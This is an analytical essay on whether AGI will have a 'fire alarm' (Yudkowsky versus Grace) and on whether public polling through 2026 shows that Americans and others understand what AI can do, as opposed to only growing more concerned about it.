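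Yudkowsky explains this as pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone stays calm while watching the others and takes their calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm gets people to leave, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, because everyone knows the others have heard it too and so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people can always explain away the signs. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. Even people at the forefront of a field have misread how close they were to a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw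 the first one.

Yudkowsky also suspected that many confident forecasts about AI had little basis. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people offered tentative answers.

The essay suggests a test for people who feel too unsure about AI to act. They can imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of when AGI will arrive and thinks it right to act on it. If their hesitation disappears, it came from concern about what other people think rather than uncertainty about AI.

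AI researchers may show a similar gap between private belief and public talk. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that they sound far calmer in public than in surveys, where half of them gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe. People may answer survey questions without thinking much about them, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone is hiding fear.

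### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who studies expert forecasts about AI, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* that even real fire alarms don't work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. People who do leave a building often leave because an authority requires it or the noise is unbearable. An alarm can also alert people who were asleep or couldn't see the smoke.

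Grace thinks concern normally grows step by step, without needing a single event to convince everybody at once. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and someone gets up to look. Fear of embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. Countries began banning the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a scientific report in 1976, but smaller groups of researchers had already been worried enough to investigate.

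Grace also questions whether embarrassment explains the experiment. Participants who hadn't reported the smoke said they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier study by Darley and Latané, people who heard someone having a seizure were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though those others couldn't see what they did. If Grace is right, calm colleagues may change what a person believes about AI as well as what the person dares to say.

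On this account, more can be done about the problem. Grace points out that people build fire alarms, and suggests agreeing in advance on measurable signs of danger and what to do when they appear. It also helps if someone speaks first, if people can discuss a worry in pairs before raising it in a large group, and if they can cite evidence besides their own impressions. An office could apply the last two to AI by having staff test a tool in pairs and then post the results, including failures.

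### Whether 2026 was the alarm

Public concern within the AI industry grew quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. According to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

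Yudkowsky's essay imagined that when AGI lacked only its last piece, heads of major research groups would still be writing articles about the folly of worrying. Several of the most prominent now say that worrying is reasonable, which contradicts part of what Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky called the details of that scenario implausibly specific, and the essay's main prediction was that no sign would settle the matter for everyone.

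That prediction has been correct so far. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's later plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to turn regulation to their own advantage. Forecasters still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* says that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI has reached that standard, but this didn't lead people to agree on what it means.

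The events of 2026 look more like the gradual process Grace describes, in which a few people speak first and make it easier for others to join them. But they don't show which of the two accounts is right. Yudkowsky allowed for a general panic before AGI and said that it would match the real timing only by coincidence, so almost any amount of public alarm before AGI arrives is compatible with his argument. The clearest evidence against it would be if sceptics and believers had both accepted a sign in advance, and both acted when it appeared.

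Alarm about AI can also spread without much understanding of what it can do. Someone who hears that the head of an AI company wants to slow AI development learns that worrying is respectable, but doesn't learn whether AI can do a particular task, such as checking a contract.

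## Whether the public has learned as use has grown

About a third of American adults had used a chatbot in 2024, and about half use one in 2026. If using AI teaches people what it can do, the public should know more than it did. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI every year since 2021, but mostly about how much they have heard, how much they think they know and how they feel. Among the repeated questions, one that Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 seems to come closest to the subject of what AI can do, and the answers changed only a little.

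### Hearing about AI and feeling informed

In February 2026, 96% of American adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The share who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose from 72% to 87% in 18 months. Rogers called having heard of an innovation "awareness-knowledge", and for AI it has spread about as easily as he would have predicted.

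Pew also asked, for the first time, what technology people think of first when they think of AI. Besides the 29% who named chatbots, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 6% mentioned generative AI or large language models. There is no earlier result to compare these with, and they don't measure what people know about AI's abilities, since someone who thinks first of robots may still know that AI can write software.

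Surveys differ on whether people feel they know more about AI than they used to. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of adults call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. But Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount went from 47% in April 2025 to 45% in March 2026, a difference that could be chance. Over the same 11 months, the share who had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. Internationally, the share of people who say they understand AI well stayed about the same from 2022 to 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

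These self-ratings can mislead in both directions. Someone who had read two articles about ChatGPT in 2023 might have felt well informed then, but less so in 2026 after discovering how much there is to know. Their self-rating would have fallen even though they had learned a lot. Someone else might feel more knowledgeable only because the subject now comes up every day.

### What "LLM" stands for

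A quiz question avoids this problem because it has a right answer. In April 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for in descriptions of tools like ChatGPT. Only 34% correctly answered "large language model", and 48% weren't sure. Among people who use AI every day, 41% got it right.

The daily users' lead is uncertain. Only 18% of the sample, or about 180 people, used AI daily. If 41% of them and 34% of the whole sample knew the answer, about 32% of the other 820 did, which leaves a gap of 9 points with a margin of error of about 8. Age may explain much of the gap, since 60% of Gen Z knew the answer, compared with 18% of baby boomers. Millennials were the most likely to use AI daily, but 44% of them knew the answer, a smaller share than in Gen Z.

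Even a large gap would be weak evidence about whether people understand what AI can do. A bookkeeper who regularly uses a chatbot may know which kinds of invoice it misreads without knowing what the initials mean. Someone who learned the initials from a newspaper may still believe that chatbots look up their answers in an encyclopedia.

In a 2023 quiz on digital knowledge, Pew asked the better question of how large language models produce their answers. IT-Online reports that 32% of adults knew they use patterns of words. Knowing this comes closer to what Rogers called principles knowledge, and it could help people see why a chatbot can write fluently and still be wrong. But people can know this without knowing which tasks a current system can do, and Pew appears not to have asked the question again.

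### The one repeated question about what AI can do

In May 2023 Gallup asked 5,458 adults whether AI performs each of nine tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. Marken and Nicola report in *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* that 60% thought AI was at least as good as people at helping students with coursework, while about two-thirds thought it was worse at driving (68%), giving medical advice (62%) and recommending whom to hire (69%). The figures in parentheses come from Tech.co.

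By 2026 the share who thought AI was worse than people had fallen by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but had hardly changed for hiring. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as people. Homework was the only task where the share who thought AI was better rose, from 26% to 29%.

The changes go in the right direction, since AI has improved at most of these tasks, but the public's estimates could still have become less accurate. Suppose that in 2023 AI could do three of ten tasks as well as a person, and the average adult thought it could do two. By 2026 it can do seven, and the average adult thinks it can do three. The estimate has risen by one task, but the error has grown from one task to four. Gallup's figures may reflect something like this, because the first survey came two months after GPT-4's release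 and the models have improved enormously since then. Nobody can calculate the real error, though, because Gallup has no list of correct answers to compare with what people said.

Hands-on use doesn't explain the pattern of the changes very well either. Opinions of AI's driving changed the most, but chatting with an AI system doesn't show people how well it drives. They are more likely to have read about driverless taxis or seen one. Opinions of AI's homework help changed less, though it is one of the most visible uses of chatbots. Learning from use better explains the change for medical advice, since 20% of adults told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that they had used AI for it.

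Two other findings hint that the public has raised its estimate of AI. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites research which found that Americans generally saw AI as warm and competent, and increasingly so over time. In March 2026 a slight majority told Quinnipiac University that AI was developing faster than they had expected. These respondents had noticed progress, but they could have learned of it from headlines rather than from using AI.

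Pollsters could find out whether the public has learned by asking every year whether AI can do the same 20 tasks and comparing the answers with what the best systems can do that year, but none appears to do this.

### Concern has followed a path of its own

There are far more data on whether people like what is happening with AI. McClain and Park (2026) report Pew's longest series in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) updates the Quinnipiac figures to September.

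| Answer | First | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% (2021) | 52% (2023) | 52% (2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (Apr 2025) | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sept 2026) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs (Pew) | 64% (2024) | | 71% (2026) |
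| AI will mean fewer jobs (Gallup) | 75% (2023) | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| AI will mean fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% (Apr 2025) | | 70% (Mar 2026) |

The pollsters agree that more people now expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about general concern. In Pew's polls, concern rose once, between 2022 and 2023, and has been flat since. In Gallup's, it fell for two years and then rose again. In Quinnipiac's, the share of people expecting more harm than good had risen 11 points by March 2026, while the share with no opinion fell 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell only 4, so many of the new pessimists probably had no firm view before.

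The Pew average also hides two large movements that cancel out. Since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Public opinion of AI is also negative in other polls, but these don't show a trend. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and NORC, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A new monthly index from Axios and the polling firm CivicScience stood at 41.8 out of 100 in its first release in October, on the negative side of the scale.

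### Why concern says so little about understanding

The Axios index illustrates the difficulty. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives results for two of the six questions the index combines. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 points on whether AI will speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by about 30 points on whether it will create more jobs. Someone who gives the more common answer to both questions expects AI to do a great deal of useful work, and therefore thinks it is very capable, but their answer on jobs still lowers the index.

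The reasons people give for worrying support the same conclusion. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. His fear depends on AI driving well. Other people fear that employers will replace staff with a poor but cheap substitute, and a poll on concern does not distinguish between these fears.

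Wanting AI to slow down isn't a sign of ignorance either. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in the same month as the AP-NORC poll, so he could have given the same answer as the 64%.

Trends in public concern about AI therefore don't show whether people understand it better. Concern may rise because people have learned that AI can do their jobs, but it could also rise without their learning anything.

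### The familiarity hypothesis

Some people in industry and government nevertheless expect support for a technology to grow as knowledge of it spreads. According to the familiarity hypothesis, people who know a technology better like it more. The idea came partly from polls on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Most Americans had heard little about it in the 2000s, but those who had heard more were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks.

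Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the hypothesis in a 2009 experiment, *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, with more than 1,800 Americans. Some read a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks, and the rest did not. The hypothesis predicts that readers would become more favourable overall, but they split according to their values. Those who valued free enterprise and respect for authority came to see more benefit, while those who valued equality and collective responsibility came to see more risk. Without the information, the two groups held similar views. Kahan and colleagues also found that people whose values inclined them to like new technology were more likely to have already learned about nanotechnology, which would explain the earlier polls even if knowledge had no effect on support.

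The experiment gave people only a paragraph or two to read, and years of using an AI product could affect them differently. *Adopting AI: How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt*, by Michael Horowitz and colleagues, came closer to studying that kind of experience. It used surveys of American adults in 2018 and 2020 about four uses of AI: driving, surgery, weapons and defence against computer attacks. People with more knowledge and experience of AI were more likely to support every use except weapons. People who already used ride-sharing apps, and so were used to letting someone else drive, were keener on self-driving cars. But support was lower when AI would take over something in people's own lives, particularly a task they were used to doing themselves.

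In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found across several studies that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were typically more willing to use it, even though they tended to think it was less capable and less ethical. They were also more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need a human mind, such as writing a poem.

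Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Horowitz and colleagues asked, some years before ChatGPT, whether society should allow certain systems. Tully and colleagues asked mainly whether people wanted to use AI themselves. Someone who understands how chatbots work may support the use of AI in operating theatres and still prefer to write their own wedding speech. Approval is an unreliable sign of knowledge, and in Tully and colleagues' study the people who were keener to use AI knew less about it.

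The relationship may also change over time. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters from 2021 to 2025. At the start they hardly used generative AI. As they began trying it and said they understood it better, their opinion of it worsened and they became less willing to learn it. Their attitudes were at their lowest in 2022, but by 2025 they were stable and generally positive. A researcher who stopped after a year would have concluded that people like AI less as they get to know it, and one who compared only the later years might have concluded the opposite. The tools also improved a great deal over this period, so the painters may have been judging a different product each time.

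### Heavy users and everyone else

Most one-time surveys find that heavy users like AI more than others do. The largest differences come from *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), a poll of 1,501 adults that Morning Consult conducted in May 2026 for the Washington AI Network, a forum on AI policy. The 18% who use AI several times a day differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. On regulating AI, these frequent users trusted the head of an AI company over their member of Congress by 44% to 34%, while the public preferred their member of Congress by 34% to 26%. About two-thirds of the frequent users supported an AI data centre in their area, compared with about a third of the public.

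The same poll gives a little evidence on whether heavy users are more careful. Of the daily users, 34% said they always check AI's answers against another source, compared with 15% of all adults. Yet 58% of the heavy users had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere, roughly twice the share of the public. They ask AI for more, so they have more chances both to check its answers and to act on them unchecked.

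The network released these figures on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it gives the full results only to journalists who ask. A more open survey found much smaller differences. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,320 adults in June and July for its *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026). The report counts people as heavy users if they used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and as light users if they used it less.

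| Expect a negative effect over ten years, or oppose | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| On education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| On jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| On privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| New data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Only 17% of Annenberg's heavy users supported a local data centre, compared with two-thirds of Morning Consult's. Annenberg defines heavy use more loosely, but that isn't enough to explain the gap. Of its heavy users, 47% used AI almost every day. Even if every supporter were in that group, only about 36% of the group would be in favour (17 ÷ 47). The way the pollsters found their respondents may matter more. Annenberg drew its panel at random from the population, while Morning Consult surveyed people online and weighted the answers afterwards. Some people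 rush through online surveys giving agreeable answers, and they would be counted as heavy users who view everything about AI favourably.

Annenberg's figures also help explain how users can view AI more favourably while society becomes more worried about it. Heavy users are much more hopeful than non-users about education, where AI may have helped them personally. But they are just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy, where a good experience with a chatbot doesn't show what will happen to other people.

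The growth in chatbot use was also too small to change public opinion much. Users in Annenberg's survey were about 19 points less negative about AI than non-users. Even if using AI caused that whole difference, the roughly 16-point growth in chatbot use between 2024 and 2026 would have made the public only about 3 points less negative (0.16 × 19), and a few months of bad news could easily cancel that. The effect would be smaller still if part of the difference exists because people who dislike AI avoid it.

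New users may also be less keen than the early ones. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 60% say they aren't interested, according to The Next Web (2026). If employers or schools push some of these people into using AI, they will probably lower users' average opinion of it even if nobody changes their mind.

### Outside North America and Europe

Use of AI and attitudes toward it vary more between countries than within the United States, so comparing countries is a further test of whether use makes people comfortable with AI. If it does, people should be calmest in the countries with the most users. In a survey cited by Stanford HAI, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia used AI at work at least fairly regularly, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. In poorer countries, online surveys like this one mostly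 reach educated people in cities, so the true figures there are probably lower.

China fits the expectation. People there and in Indonesia are the most excited about AI of all the countries Ipsos surveys, and fewer than half of Chinese respondents say AI products make them nervous. The share of Chinese respondents who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 9 points between 2022 and 2025. India does not fit, because the share of people there who say AI makes them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed, while the share who are excited rose by only 2.

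Even in China, early enthusiasm for ChatGPT gradually turned into concern, according to a study by Liu and Lyu cited in the research review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). The study found that media hype contributed to the change, as did people thinking harder about ChatGPT's effects on society.

Survey results from New Zealand make it especially hard to argue that people who understand AI will relax about it. In 2026, 72% of New Zealanders said they had a good understanding of AI and 65% said it made them nervous (Ipsos, 2026). The average share who said they were nervous across 32 countries was 50%, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. The share of New Zealanders who were excited about AI fell from 44% to 40% in a year. However, respondents rated their own understanding, so they may be confident rather than well informed.

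Economic expectations seem to divide countries more clearly than AI use does. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links a country's excitement about AI to its economic outlook. In Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the Emirates, South Korea and India, more than 60% of people expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs. India is among the hopeful countries even though its nervousness about AI has risen fastest, so job expectations can't fully explain how people feel about AI. None of these surveys asked people what AI can do.

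### What use could have caused

The jump in American concern about AI came too early for hands-on use to explain all of it. Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's launch (Pew Research Center, 2026). But by July 2023 only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT, according to another Pew survey. If 38% of those users were already more concerned than excited, like the public as a whole, then at most 62% of them could have become so. Even if all of that 62% did, the national figure would have risen by only 11 points (0.62 × 18). The other 3 points or so must have come from people who had not used ChatGPT. Non-users probably contributed much more than that, since it is very unlikely that every user who wasn't already more concerned than excited became so.

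The same change happened elsewhere at the same time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and in the summer of 2023, and finds that people had become less willing to accept AI in four of seven kinds of decision. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that in 17 countries studied before ChatGPT and again in late 2024, trust fell and worry rose as use increased. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes in its surveys shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023 and have changed little since. A burst of news that reached many countries at once would produce this pattern, whereas growing use would have produced a steadier change, because it continued for three more years.

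Young Americans are the group whose concern is most likely to have been affected by using AI, since they use chatbots the most and their concern has risen as use has grown. But fear for their careers explains the rise at least as well. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. In an August 2026 survey that Berkowitz mentions, more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. People aged 50 to 64 have also become slightly more likely to expect job losses, yet their concern has fallen. This may be because job losses worry people less when they are close to retirement.

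Politics has changed opinion of AI independently of use. Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats from 2021 on, but by June 2025 the two were about level, at 50% and 51%, according to a Pew article in Prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In September 2026, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Differences in use can't explain the gap, because Annenberg found that 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users. A more likely reason is that a Republican president opposes slowing AI down.

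Annenberg also interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, which gives the clearest view of opinion changing with little change in use. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, with increases of 11 or 12 points among non-users, light users and heavy users alike, although some people had moved between these groups by the second interview. Over the same months, reported AI use fell slightly, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed. Data centres had become an issue in several election campaigns, and people can come to oppose them over electricity bills they might raise without changing their opinion of AI.

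The main difference that use might still explain is heavy users' optimism about fields such as education. Good experiences may have made them optimistic, or optimistic people may use AI more. Annenberg already asks the same people about their use and expectations more than once. If it also asked them which of a dozen tasks AI can do, it could see whether people who started using AI between interviews had learned more than those who did not.
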